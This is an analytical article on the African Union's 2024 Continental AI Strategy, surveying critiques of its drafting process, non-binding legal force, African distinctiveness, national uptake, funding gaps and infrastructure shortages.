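# Criticism and assessments of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

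## What the Strategy says and how it was written

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) ("the Strategy") is a plan for how African countries should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence between 2025 and 2030. It is addressed to all 55 member states of the African Union (AU) but does not bind them. Ministers adopted it in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024, five months after telling the AU's secretariat to speed up the drafting. Academics, civil society groups and research institutes have since argued about whether it governs anything, who will pay for it, whose interests shaped it and whether it deals with the risks of the most capable AI systems. Much of that argument depends on what kind of organisation the AU is.

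### Who decides in the AU

The AU began work in 2002 as the successor to the Organisation of African Unity. The Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, makes the AU's most important decisions, according to AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency. The AU Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafts texts and coordinates their implementation. The Executive Council, made up of ministers, ranks between the two and follows the guidance of committees of the responsible ministers on technical subjects. The AU also works through regional economic communities, which are groupings of neighbouring states such as ECOWAS in West Africa and the East African Community.

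AU members normally create legal obligations towards one another through treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The process is slow. The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, dates from 2014 and entered into force only in June 2023. The treaty behind the African Medicines Agency had 28 ratifications by February 2025, so about half the continent's states were still not bound by it.

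A strategy avoids the wait because states do not sign or ratify it, and a state that ignores it breaches no obligation. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes a strategy as a detailed long-term plan that often comes before legislation and does not ordinarily create institutions. The ministers in Accra endorsed the Strategy within a long decision on the work of several technical committees, recorded in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024). Near the top, they stressed that the decision "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". That sentence covers everything in the decision, including the African Games, so it applies to the Strategy but was not aimed at AI in particular.

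### Contents and timetable

The Strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas: harnessing the benefits of AI, addressing its risks, building capabilities, fostering cooperation and stimulating investment. The body treats governance and regulation as a separate sixth area. The fifteen action areas under these headings fit the six-area version well.

| Focus area | Action areas (AU numbering) |
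|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Governance systems and rules, regional and national (1) |
| Maximising benefits | AI in the public sector (2), in priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education (3), in private firms (4) and in start-ups (5) |
| Building capabilities | Datasets and computing infrastructure (6), information integrity and media literacy (7), skills (8), research and innovation (9) |
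| Minimising risks | Ethical principles (10), technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Investment | Public and private investment (12) |
| Cooperation | Among African states (13), in global AI governance (14), partnerships with other regions (15) |

The Strategy is primarily a development plan. Eight of its fifteen action areas are meant to spread AI or build the means of making it (2 to 6, 8, 9 and 12). Four concern rules or harms (1, 7, 10 and 11), and the remaining three concern cooperation. This balance matters for later criticism because the regulatory framework takes up a minority of the pages.

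Each action area comes with recommendations and "associated actions", which vary widely in how easy they are to verify. It is easy to check whether two forums on financing responsible AI have taken place between 2025 and 2030, or whether a regional fund for responsible AI, a regional instrument on cross-border data transfers and an African AI readiness index exist. It is harder to check whether the awareness of the public and private sectors has been raised. Ministers adopted the Strategy before the detailed planning was done. Under the Strategy, the AU Commission is to develop a separate five-year implementation plan.

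The Strategy's timetable has two phases. After preparatory work in 2024, Phase 1 runs through 2025 and 2026, when the AU and its members should create governance frameworks, write national AI strategies, start raising money, train staff and appoint an AI advisory board. A midterm review follows in 2027. Phase 2 begins in 2028 and contains what the AU calls the core projects, so there are at most three years to carry them out. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a policy database entry that an analyst updated in May 2026, still gives the 2025–2030 period and the 2027 review.

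The Strategy leaves most of the work to member states, which have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, or turning the continental text into national strategies, laws or institutions. The African Union (AU) is to coordinate, train officials, represent the continent abroad and help find money. By the AU's count, six countries had a stand-alone AI strategy when it wrote the document: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The Strategy acknowledges that states differ widely in electricity supply, broadband, skills and data law, and promises support suited to those differences. Any assessment of implementation therefore has to judge the AU Commission separately from the 55 governments, over which it has little power.

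### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The process began in 2019, when African communications ministers met at Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt. They asked member states to set up a working group on AI to study a common African position, a continent-wide framework for training and an AI think tank.

Little of what came next was public. Yilma and Wodajo found that the working group, chaired by Egypt, did not meet until February 2021, when its announced mission was to develop a single African AI strategy. It then dropped out of public view. In May 2022 a report said that AUDA-NEPAD and an AU expert panel on emerging technologies were drafting a strategy, but outsiders could not tell whether this was the same project. The AU's own account of the drafting omits these years and resumes in November 2023, when ministers meeting in Addis Ababa approved a "conceptual framework", the draft of which the AU had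 presented as the foundation for a continental strategy.

On 14–15 February 2024, the Executive Council endorsed the framework and instructed the AU Commission to expedite a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations from 19 to 24 April, and by May it had a text ready for validation, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). More than 130 ministers and experts met by video from 11 to 13 June, and the ministers endorsed the Strategy unanimously, according to the African Union's press release *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council also endorsed it in Accra on 18–19 July.

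The AU hurried to finish the Strategy because it wanted an agreed African position in time for negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations member states were due to adopt at the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, told the ministers in Accra that the Strategy and a companion text, the African Digital Compact, would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those talks. Yilma and Wodajo conclude from this that the Strategy was mainly a negotiating paper. The summit deadline explains the pace of work in 2024 but not in the four years before, and an earlier start would have left room for a longer consultation.

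It is uncertain whether the heads of state ever endorsed the Strategy. The Assembly next met in ordinary session in February 2025. The African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2025) from that session opens with nineteen decisions, numbered 903 to 921, none of which endorses the Strategy. An endorsement could still appear elsewhere in the record or have been made at the February 2026 session. An African Union (2025) press release on an AI event in May 2025 still described the Strategy as adopted by the Executive Council.

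Adoption by ministers is an ordinary route for a text of this kind. Since 2017 the Assembly has had a rule that it takes no more than three strategic items at each summit and delegates other appropriate business to the ministers on the Executive Council. It has followed the rule loosely, and in February 2025 the heads of state were still asking the Commission for proposals to put it into practice.

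The Strategy came closer to a broad political endorsement outside the AU's formal processes, when delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025. The declaration includes commitments to national AI policies in line with the Strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*. Yilma and Wodajo write that almost every AU member state signed it, as did the AU.

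### The open letter

The first organised criticism concerned the process. On 22 July 2024 the civic technology group Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and the researcher Kristophina Shilongo sent the AU Commission an open letter addressed to the heads of state. Nearly 45 organisations and individuals signed. They expected the Assembly to adopt the Strategy that month, and asked for full participation at that meeting, a commitment by member states to implement the AU's existing Data Policy Framework, and better channels between the AU and civil society.

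The letter requesting a seat in the room came three days too late. Its organisers were waiting for an Assembly, but the Executive Council adopted the Strategy, at a session that DT Next's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost Africa's advancement* described as a prelude to the AU's mid-year meeting. Their mistake is understandable, and it lends some support to their complaint about transparency, because they follow African technology policy for a living and still misjudged which body would decide and when.

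In a later essay, Shilongo and the two organisations set out the complaint in more detail. The AU Commission had announced the April sessions at short notice, allowed six days for four large themes and closed its online form on 25 April. Participants had a concept note to work from. When the AU consulted on its Data Policy Framework in 2021, the period was almost as short, but the public at least saw a framework. They cite the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, which lists "popular participation" among the Union's objectives, and argue that urgency does not exempt the AU from it.

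They also report that several signatories asked the organisers for a copy of the adopted Strategy, which means those signatories had signed the letter without having seen the text. The organisers took some of the blame for that. The letter is evidence of how the AU made the Strategy, but it offers little evidence about the quality of the contents. KICTANet, a Kenyan network for technology policy, has a copy of the May draft on its website, so the text did circulate beyond official channels, though this falls far short of an official call for comments on a draft.

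The AU had not replied when the organisers wrote their essay, which is undated but refers to the September summit as upcoming. The AU may have replied later.

The African Union's list of contributors is fairly long, which weighs against the charge of exclusion. The acknowledgments credit officials from the AU's own departments, its human rights commission, its police cooperation body and its counter-terrorism centre. They also credit five regional economic communities, eleven members of the working group on AI, the African Development Bank, the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, the UN's Economic Commission for Africa and UNESCO, which gave technical support. No company or independent civil society organisation is credited by name. Civil society is represented by ECOSOCC, an organ of the AU, and perhaps by three individuals named without an affiliation. The African Union consulted widely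 among institutions, while people outside them could contribute through the April sessions and the online form. Several of the letter's signatories used both.

### Who has assessed the Strategy

The reception was warm at first. Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad*, a later assessment by one of the letter's organisers, notes considerable applause from policymakers, data scientists and development organisations, much of it for the Strategy's timing. More critical readings have come from legal scholars, among them Kinfe Yilma at Leeds and Kebene Wodajo at ETH Zurich, who introduced a group of journal articles on AI governance in Africa. Some of the assessors had helped to write the Strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024), published less than six weeks after Accra, calls the Strategy a significant milestone and announces a detailed analysis of it. The same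 page discloses that the Center's chief executive, Rachel Adams, and its researcher Ayantola Alayande were "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultation. Adams is one of three people listed without an affiliation in the Strategy's acknowledgments, which do not name Alayande. The Center also pointed to critical gaps, for example in international partnerships and data governance. It had an interest in praising work its staff had contributed to, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

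## Whether the Strategy governs anything

Yilma and Wodajo make the fullest case against the Strategy as a means of governing AI. They argue that it neither creates rules nor sets out a path to creating them, and that little in it is distinctively African, which gives governments strong reason to borrow their AI rules from Europe.

### The argument from purpose

The AU never explained why it chose a strategy over a treaty or a code, so Yilma and Wodajo infer the reason from the record. Besides the chairperson's speech about "advocacy instruments", they cite the ministers' decision, which asked member states to support implementation of the Strategy and the African Digital Compact, to have their UN missions press the Compact's recommendations in New York, and to promote the Strategy in global talks on AI governance. The last two requests concern diplomacy. Yilma and Wodajo conclude that the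 AU wanted to contribute to a global framework more than to build a regional one.

Yilma and Wodajo also examine what the AU means by asking governments to "domesticate" the Strategy. Domesticating a regional text ordinarily means passing laws or setting up institutions that give effect to it, but here it means only writing a national AI strategy in line with the continental one. The Strategy also proposes a regional AI ethics board, an advisory board and ethics guidelines, and mentions new or amended laws on data protection, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Yilma and Wodajo cannot reconcile these measures with the narrow meaning of "domesticate". They also find no path to a continental AI treaty or to soft law (agreed but non-binding rules), and write that the Strategy "can hardly be taken as an AI governance instrument".

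The speech is poor evidence of what the AU meant to do with the Strategy after the UN talks. Those talks ended in September 2024, but the Strategy's timetable starts in 2025 and includes a review in 2027, which a paper written only for the talks would not have needed.

The contradiction is also smaller than it first appears. In its call for action, the African Union asks member states for "national AI strategies and governance mechanisms", and separately for "agile regulatory instruments" on the safety and security of advanced systems. It therefore wants regulation as well as strategies, and a government can sensibly write the strategy first. The ethics guidelines would also be soft law if the AU issued them. A narrower but serious objection remains, which is that the AU did not commit itself to a treaty or model law, or set a date for either. Governments that want to legislate can take topics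 from the Strategy, but it contains no draft clauses.

### From strategy to law

The European Union (EU) began in the same way, as Yilma and Wodajo point out. In April 2018 the European Commission published a paper on AI that proposed ethics guidelines, which an expert group delivered in 2019. In December 2018 the Commission published a coordinated plan, in which it hinted that the EU might need legislation to close gaps in its safety and liability rules. A few EU members had national strategies before the EU did, just as some African states had them before the AU. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. At the same pace, the AU would have a law in about 2030, so it was early for a critic to ask for one in 2025.

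The European Commission can propose laws that bind all 27 EU members once the European Parliament and the member governments agree, but the AU Commission has no such power. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the Strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument, though the AU has not promised one. After the AU named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, its champion for AI and digital health, Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questioned whether the AU has the institutions to turn that leadership into binding and enforceable policy.

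The table compares the Strategy with three other regional texts. The Council of Europe, which sponsored one of them, is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

| Text | Legal force | Enforcement | Funding | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding in all 27 member states | National regulators and the European Commission, with fines | EU budget for the Commission's AI Office; states pay for their own regulators | Specific duties since August 2025; Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
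| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it once five have done so | States report to a conference of the parties; no fines | Council of Europe provides the secretariat; no implementation fund | No separate rules |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance and ethics (2024) | Voluntary | None | No dedicated fund | Separate voluntary guide on generative AI (2025) |
| AU Strategy (2024) | Non-binding | None; midterm review in 2027 | AU Commission and states to raise the money | States to write rules for "advanced and complex" systems |

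The Strategy is similar in legal force to the ASEAN guide, but critics usually compare it with the EU's rules, which set the most demanding standard. The Council of Europe's convention is a better model for a possible AU treaty because it binds states without creating a powerful central regulator. Countries outside Europe can also join by invitation. An African government that wanted binding commitments on AI before 2030 could seek to do so, though this would bring in more European law.

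Several African governments are moving towards AI legislation on their own. Yilma and Wodajo knew of legislative proposals only in Morocco and Ethiopia when they wrote in 2025, but Okolo and Raji also record a 2023 Kenyan bill on robotics and AI, and four consolidated AI bills that passed second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. Ethiopia best fits the idea of strategy first and law second. Its 2024 AI policy describes itself as a "foundational document" for later legislation, and the Ethiopian AI Institute has since drafted a law that bans certain systems and carries criminal penalties. Morocco drafted its bill without a national AI strategy. There is no evidence that the Strategy prompted either country's bill.

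### How much of it is African

The AU presents the Strategy as "Africa-centric", but Yilma and Wodajo argue that much of it follows concepts from Western intergovernmental organisations. Their first evidence is a dialogue that AU officials and drafters of the Strategy attended in March 2024, four months before adoption. The host was the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments use. The organisers reported that the dialogue was an opportunity to share best practices that could inform the Strategy. This shows that the drafters had contact with the OECD, but someone would have to match passages in the Strategy to OECD texts to show that they borrowed from it.

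The chapter on regulation is stronger evidence. It commits African AI governance to considering best practices "both within the region and globally", and names three examples: the EU AI Act, a Canadian AI and data act and a "UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation". Canada never enacted its bill, and the UK never had a regulation by that name. A drafter who had studied the three as models would have noticed this, so the list looks more like an attempt to mention respected jurisdictions than a plan to copy any of them. It still directs an African official who needs a template to the EU AI Act, because that is the only one of the three that exists as law.

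Jake Effoduh, a legal scholar, calls this kind of borrowing "normative mimicry". In Yilma and Wodajo's summary of his argument, African governments and regional bodies adopt outside norms while depending on outside institutions, and their room to make policy shrinks. Effoduh works in Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school that studies how international rules carry forward colonial inequalities. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) extend the point to the technology, arguing that developers train models largely on data from powerful countries, so the models misrepresent other societies, and that new technology hubs in the global South do not by themselves change whose knowledge counts.

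In the closest textual study, published in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) looked for distinctively African ethics in the continental texts and the five national strategies then published in English (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda). The main candidate was Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that scholars often sum up as "a person is a person through others". Among the national strategies, only Benin's reflected it, and indirectly, in a list of values that included peace and solidarity. The continental Strategy names Ubuntu in a passage saying that ethical principles for AI should "respect" African values. Yilma reads that verb as a sign that the AU treats AI as a threat to those values and does not use them to define good AI. The AU's own development agency had called for "defining African AI ethics" in a white paper in early 2024, but the Strategy left that task out.

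Yilma's other findings make this omission easier to forgive. Yilma argues that Ubuntu is too vague to guide a developer, that its meaning has shifted over time, and that it is not a pan-African ethic. Philosophers who write about "African ethics" usually leave out North Africa, and South Africa left Ubuntu out of its current constitution. If this is right, the drafters had no agreed continental ethic to write down, and inventing one in a few months would have been worse than leaving it undefined. Yilma says scholars and policymakers should define one next.

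Other readers find the Strategy more distinctively African. Okolo and Raji point to its classification of risks. While the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, the AU sorts risks by the kind of harm: environmental damage, system faults such as bias, structural harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The environmental category covers electronic waste and data centres' water use, which matter on a continent with a long record of pollution by foreign mining and oil companies. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge published the opposite reading to Effoduh's, arguing that the AU consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry". The writer Nanjala Nyabola criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu but, according to Yilma and Wodajo, thinks the Strategy's ethical demands point in the right direction.

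Both sides have a point because they are looking at different chapters. The Strategy describes the risks in a recognisably African way but gives regulators little guidance on what to do about them. The European model is easier to copy because a company can look up its system in the EU's tiers and find out what it must do, whereas the AU's four kinds of risk carry no duties for anyone.

Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, a Kenyan scholar of technology law, wrote in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that the Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills both adopt the EU's approach of regulating by level of risk. They support AI legislation in principle but object that European law assumes mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries already have data protection laws but no working regulator to enforce them, and an AI act could also go unenforced.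 They would start from local facts, such as how governments use AI in policing and welfare and who is harmed when it fails.

### A common position for 55 states

The best defence of the Strategy is that it was partly a negotiating paper and is useful as one. Most AU members are too small to influence AI rules alone. An agreed text gives any member's diplomats something to cite and lets members settle their differences before the final bargaining.

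Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, develops this view against the legal scholar Anu Bradford's map of digital power, which has an American model driven by companies, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one driven by regulation. Other countries are mostly recipients on that map. Spiniello reads the Strategy, together with the AU's data and free-expression texts, as an example of how states can set out shared priorities and coordinate before negotiations close. As obstacles, Spiniello notes that European rules reach foreign firms because those firms want access to the European market, and that control over infrastructure and agendas stays concentrated even where every state has a seat.

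Munga and Quansah's survey for the Carnegie Endowment, *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (2025), calls the Strategy the continent's "anchor" document because it offers all 55 members a single vision. At a ministerial dialogue that Carnegie helped organise in Kigali in April 2025, participants wanted national policies to align with the Strategy to avoid duplication, support the African free trade area and give the continent one voice. They also warned against "copy-pasting". Forty-nine countries endorsed the Africa Declaration, which is decent evidence of political support for the continental text.

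It is less clear whether the common position has won anything. The UN had published its first draft of the Global Digital Compact in April 2024, so the AU's ministers adopted their text three months into the negotiations. The Compact's main results on AI were an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. Yilma and Wodajo see hardly any room in either for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that the AU chairperson had invoked. They do not compare successive drafts of the Compact to see whether it took up African demands, which would be the way to find out if the position had any effect. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, so the AU now has a recurring forum where it can use its position.

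### The Malabo precedent

A treaty might not have done better than the Strategy. The closest precedent is the Malabo Convention, which covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. It needed fifteen ratifications to enter into force, and Mauritania supplied the fifteenth in May 2023, nine years after adoption. Forty AU members had still not ratified it. An AI treaty adopted in July 2024 and ratified at the same speed would take effect in 2033, three years after the Strategy expires.

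African countries adopted data protection laws faster than they ratified the convention. Okolo (2024), in *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa*, counted about 36 countries with such laws, so some twenty had legislated without ratifying. Yilma and Wodajo note that countries often based their laws on European models. Ghana, Mauritius and Senegal also joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty before the African convention was in force.

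Yilma and Wodajo argue from this history that states looked to Europe for detail because the convention covered its three subjects too briefly, and that a vague AI strategy will have the same effect. But the convention was binding and had a whole chapter on data protection, and governments still borrowed from Europe. A more detailed Strategy might not have stopped them. Pollicy (2025) attributes the similarity of African AI strategies partly to the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to become world standards. Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published in November 2026, add that the EU's data and AI laws apply directly beyond its borders. An African company with European customers has to meet EU rules whatever the AU publishes, and its government gains something by matching them.

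The precedent therefore weakens the simplest criticism of the Strategy, that it should have been binding. It also provides little evidence of the AU's influence, because the AU's text was not the main reason similar laws spread across the continent.

### Whether national strategies follow it

Phase 1 was meant to add to the six national AI strategies that the AU counted in the Strategy. Okolo had counted seven earlier in 2024, including Ghana and Tunisia but not Algeria, which shows how much the count depends on whether drafts are included. In September 2025 Munga and Quansah found fifteen published documents, twelve strategies and three policies, and saw little practical difference between the two. They list Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia as having published in 2024, and Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Namibia in the first quarter of 2025.

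Zimbabwe launched a strategy during 2026, which brought Carnegie's count of fifteen to at least sixteen by December. Ghana launched one too, but Carnegie may already have counted it because of a 2022 text. The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Other countries were still working on theirs. Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, reports that Gabon's officials and development partners had just reviewed a draft. South Africa withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 after AI-generated references were found in it. The total has more than doubled since Accra, but a large share of AU member states seems likely to end Phase 1 without a national strategy.

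It is harder to show that the Strategy caused the increase. Six countries had written their own strategies before it existed, and some of the 2024 texts were already under way. Kenya's strategy cites the AU's continental agenda, as Inside Privacy's *Kenya’s AI Strategy 2025–2030* notes. CIPIT's *AI Governance Landscape in the East African Region*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, goes further and credits the Strategy with directly influencing policy in the region. A citation shows that officials knew of the text, but they might have written the same thing without it.

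Munga and Quansah found that agriculture, government services and health recur as priority sectors in national strategies, and that every country treats governance and talent as foundations. The AU has the same priorities, but almost any development ministry on the continent would share them, so the overlap does not show that the Strategy shaped national plans. Kenya chose its priority uses of AI to fit its own economic programme. Yilma and Wodajo cite a finding by George Ogoh, Damian Eke and Bernd Stahl that national policies in North Africa are increasingly aligned with Europe and North America and out of step with the AU's approach. Most likely, the Strategy has encouraged governments to write strategies but has had little effect on their contents.

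Harmonisation may come sooner through the regional economic communities. The East African Community's science and technology commission was finalising a regional AI strategy for 2026–2031 in May 2026, according to EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026). The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reported that the concept note for the validation workshop calls for the regional text to align with the AU's. After the workshop, the draft needed formal adoption by a council of ministers. It was before ministers in mid-November, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. This is the clearest case so far of another African body deliberately building on the Strategy, although the regional text is also a strategy and is still in draft.

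A second bloc, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), is doing overlapping work. In July 2026 it opened consultations on national AI strategies across its 21 members, with the stated goal of harmonising policies, standards and regulations, according to *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026). It started with Kenya and Zambia, which both already had strategies. Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda belong to both COMESA and the East African Community, so their officials may soon have two regional frameworks to reconcile with the continental one. Unlike the AU, the East African Community has a regional assembly whose acts become law in the member states once their heads of state assent. If any part of the Strategy becomes binding across several countries before 2030, it is more likely to happen through that assembly than through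 the AU.

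## Money, computing power and dependence on outsiders

Most of the Strategy concerns things that cost far more than rules do, such as data centres, training and research. The African Union cites an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that Africa could gain up to $1.5 trillion from AI. It adds that generative AI could bring in $110 billion to $220 billion a year if Africa captured 5% of the worldwide gain forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. The AU does not estimate what its own plan would cost, and the Strategy's single paragraph on resources has no budget. In it, the AU promises only that it and its members will invest and will work with partners to find money, technical help, data and knowledge.

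In its May 2024 draft, the African Union asked for "ZZZ million", a placeholder amount, to launch regional programmes and referred readers to an appendix of schedules, targets and costs. The July text includes neither an amount nor the appendix. The drafters also changed the dates of two forums on financing responsible AI from early 2025 and 2027 to any time between 2025 and 2030.

The AU had a reasonable excuse for leaving out a total cost, since it cannot commit the budgets of 55 governments and the ministers in Accra had already stated that their decision should have no financial implications for the Union. But the AU Commission could have estimated the cost of its own tasks, such as an advisory board, a monitoring website and two conferences. These are cheap, and a donor or finance ministry needs a figure before it can agree to pay.

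### Sovereign capabilities and foreign money

According to the Strategy, African AI should rely primarily on investment by African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities", but finance from African companies "remains insignificant". To increase it, the African Union mainly proposes that governments declare AI a national priority and encourage companies to support AI as part of their social responsibility. It also plans to seek money and technical help from foreign governments, development agencies and global companies, and to build a regional fund from development, private and philanthropic money.

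This looks like a contradiction, because whoever pays for a data centre can usually decide where it goes, who runs it and on what terms. Effoduh complains that dependence on outside institutions leaves African governments less freedom to make policy, and that criticism applies to finance at least as well as to legal norms.

Turobov (2025) argues in *Strategic paradox* that the AU knowingly sets out ambitions before the means to achieve them exist. The essay draws on 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024, most of them general digital policies or communiqués. In these, the AU acknowledges shortages of electricity, fibre and skills, then uses them as reasons to act. In 2024, for example, it reported that three quarters of young Africans had no digital skills, while presenting the young as the people who would make Africa succeed in AI.

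This is partly a defence of the Strategy. If governments waited for reliable electricity before planning for AI, many would wait for decades, and a published plan can help attract the money it lacks. Turobov also sees a danger that the vision will drift too far from what any institution can fund or enforce. The essay's quotations show that the AU often writes this way, but it gives no counts of how often.

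Defenders can also point out that the word "primarily" leaves room for foreign money. Digital sovereignty means practical control over data, infrastructure and rules, which depends more on ownership and contracts than on the source of funding. Mauritania opened a €15 million data centre in May 2025 with EU and European Investment Bank funding, and Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, describe it as a digital sovereignty project. They are warier of Cameroon's arrangement with a private company, ST Digital, which is to help manage the national AI strategy through its own data centre. Robert Munjoma, one of the experts they consulted, warns that procurement contracts can turn a vendor's system into "opaque national infrastructure".

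The two aims are compatible only on certain terms, which the Strategy does not set. Its section on partnerships puts no conditions on foreign help, whether about ownership, access to data or publication of the agreements. It encourages governments to seek deals with cloud companies, for example, but gives no guidance on which terms to refuse.

### What governments have budgeted

Since the AU leaves most of the work to its members, national budgets matter more than its own. Kimumwe, of the Ugandan digital rights group CIPESA, found that most African countries with a finished or in-progress AI strategy or policy have neither budgeted for carrying it out nor estimated the cost. Kenya is the main exception, with a strategy costed at KSh 152 billion over five years, or about KSh 30 billion a year. Yet Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in Kenya's 2026/27 budget. The whole ICT sector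 received KSh 8.6 billion, less than a third of the AI strategy's average annual cost, and that money was mostly for broadband, digital skills and online government services.

Estimates are more common than Kimumwe suggests, as figures collected by Onunwa and Shehu show. Actual money is scarcer.

| Country | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | KSh 152 billion (about $1.1 billion) to 2030 | Cost estimate |
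| Rwanda | $76.5 million over five years | Stated need, no dedicated budget line |
| Senegal | 26 billion CFA francs (about $46 million), 2024–2028 | Cost estimate |
| Benin | 4.68 billion CFA francs (about $8.3 million), 2023–2027 | Cost estimate, to be met by the state, companies and donors |
| Ethiopia | 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), announced July 2025 | Budget for the national AI institute |
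| South Africa | R98.5 million, 2025/26 | Government allocation for research on digital capabilities, including AI |
| Nigeria | $3.5 million, 2024 | Money from UN agencies and technology companies |
| Zambia | K8 million (about $335,000) | Allocation for AI rules, training and awareness |

The large sums are estimates of need. The governments in the table have allocated a few million dollars a year or less, which can pay for an institute and some training but not for a national computing programme.

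Onunwa and Shehu also scored each country out of 24 on twelve criteria covering policy design, capacity to implement, governance and accountability, and external engagement. In October 2025, Egypt and Ethiopia came first with 20 points, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa had 19, and Botswana was last with 3. Half of the countries scored 16 or more. However, they found that while over half of the countries had published or drafted a strategy, only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or a monitoring system.

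The scores need some caution, and the country entries are more useful than the totals. The publisher, Column, is a British content and research studio. The report is presented as covering 20 countries but scores 24, and it gives Tanzania 10 points in one place and 13 in another. Budgets are only one of the twelve criteria, so Egypt could share first place without clear budget lines. Kenya's entry treats the KSh 152 billion as money the government had committed, but Kimumwe's later check of the budget does not support this. South Africa earned its 19 points with only a draft framework, and has since withdrawn its draft policy. Countries also gain points for attracting foreign AI investment, so a government could move up the table while becoming more dependent on outsiders.

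### Electricity, computing power and data

The AU's figures on infrastructure are a few years old and sometimes inconsistent. In 2024 it reported that about 590 million Africans had no electricity. Turobov quotes another AU statement from that year that just over 40% of the population had electricity. They cannot both be right, because in a population of 1.46 billion the first figure implies that about 60% had access. The AU also reported in 2024 that 37% of Africans used the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, while the Strategy puts the African share at half. According to a 2020 AU report, nearly 300 million people lived more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection.

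Africa had about 97 of the world's 5,364 large data centres in 2023, or 1.8%, according to a count cited by the African Union. Its share of the world's population is roughly ten times as large. Existing centres met about 10% of African demand. The Strategy gives no count of AI chips, but notes that universities and research institutes in most African countries lack advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models.

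The AU's response to the shortage of compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) is weaker than its diagnosis. The AU writes that Africa must invest in computing and cloud services, and that countries can save money by sharing them. But none of its listed actions on data and computing involves building or buying anything. On infrastructure, it proposes research into what Africa needs and forums to encourage investment. A shared computing centre, or a joint purchase of cloud time for African universities, would have been an obvious project for a continental body, since most members are too small to do it alone.

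The proposals on data are more concrete. The AU wants regional data pools and data markets (for example on climate), more open public datasets, and a regional instrument for moving data across borders. Rules that keep data in a country protect control over it, but they make it harder to train a model when the nearest suitable chips are abroad. The cross-border instrument responds to this problem. The AU observes that researchers struggle to use foreign computing facilities partly because of "data sovereignty regulations" and a lack of bandwidth.

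African developers have achieved the most in language technology. By October 2025, according to Onunwa and Shehu, Nigeria had launched a model for Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, and Algerian researchers had built one for Daridja and Tamazight. Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire had worked together on a voice model for Fon. In Tanzania, the Italian company Almawave was adapting its own model to Swahili. These projects cover only a few of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, but they show that small teams can make progress without a continental programme.

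New investment has improved access to infrastructure in a few places. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 pledged $1 billion in Kenya in 2024, including a data centre running on geothermal power, and Microsoft pledged R5.4 billion in South Africa. Nigeria's projects include data centres worth $120 million and $240 million. Onunwa and Shehu find that foreign AI investment is concentrated in Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, while many other countries rely on donors for general digital infrastructure. Some of the announced projects were also far from completion. Cassava Technologies planned a data centre in Kigali with the chipmaker Nvidia, but in October 2025 Onunwa and Shehu saw "nothing concrete yet".

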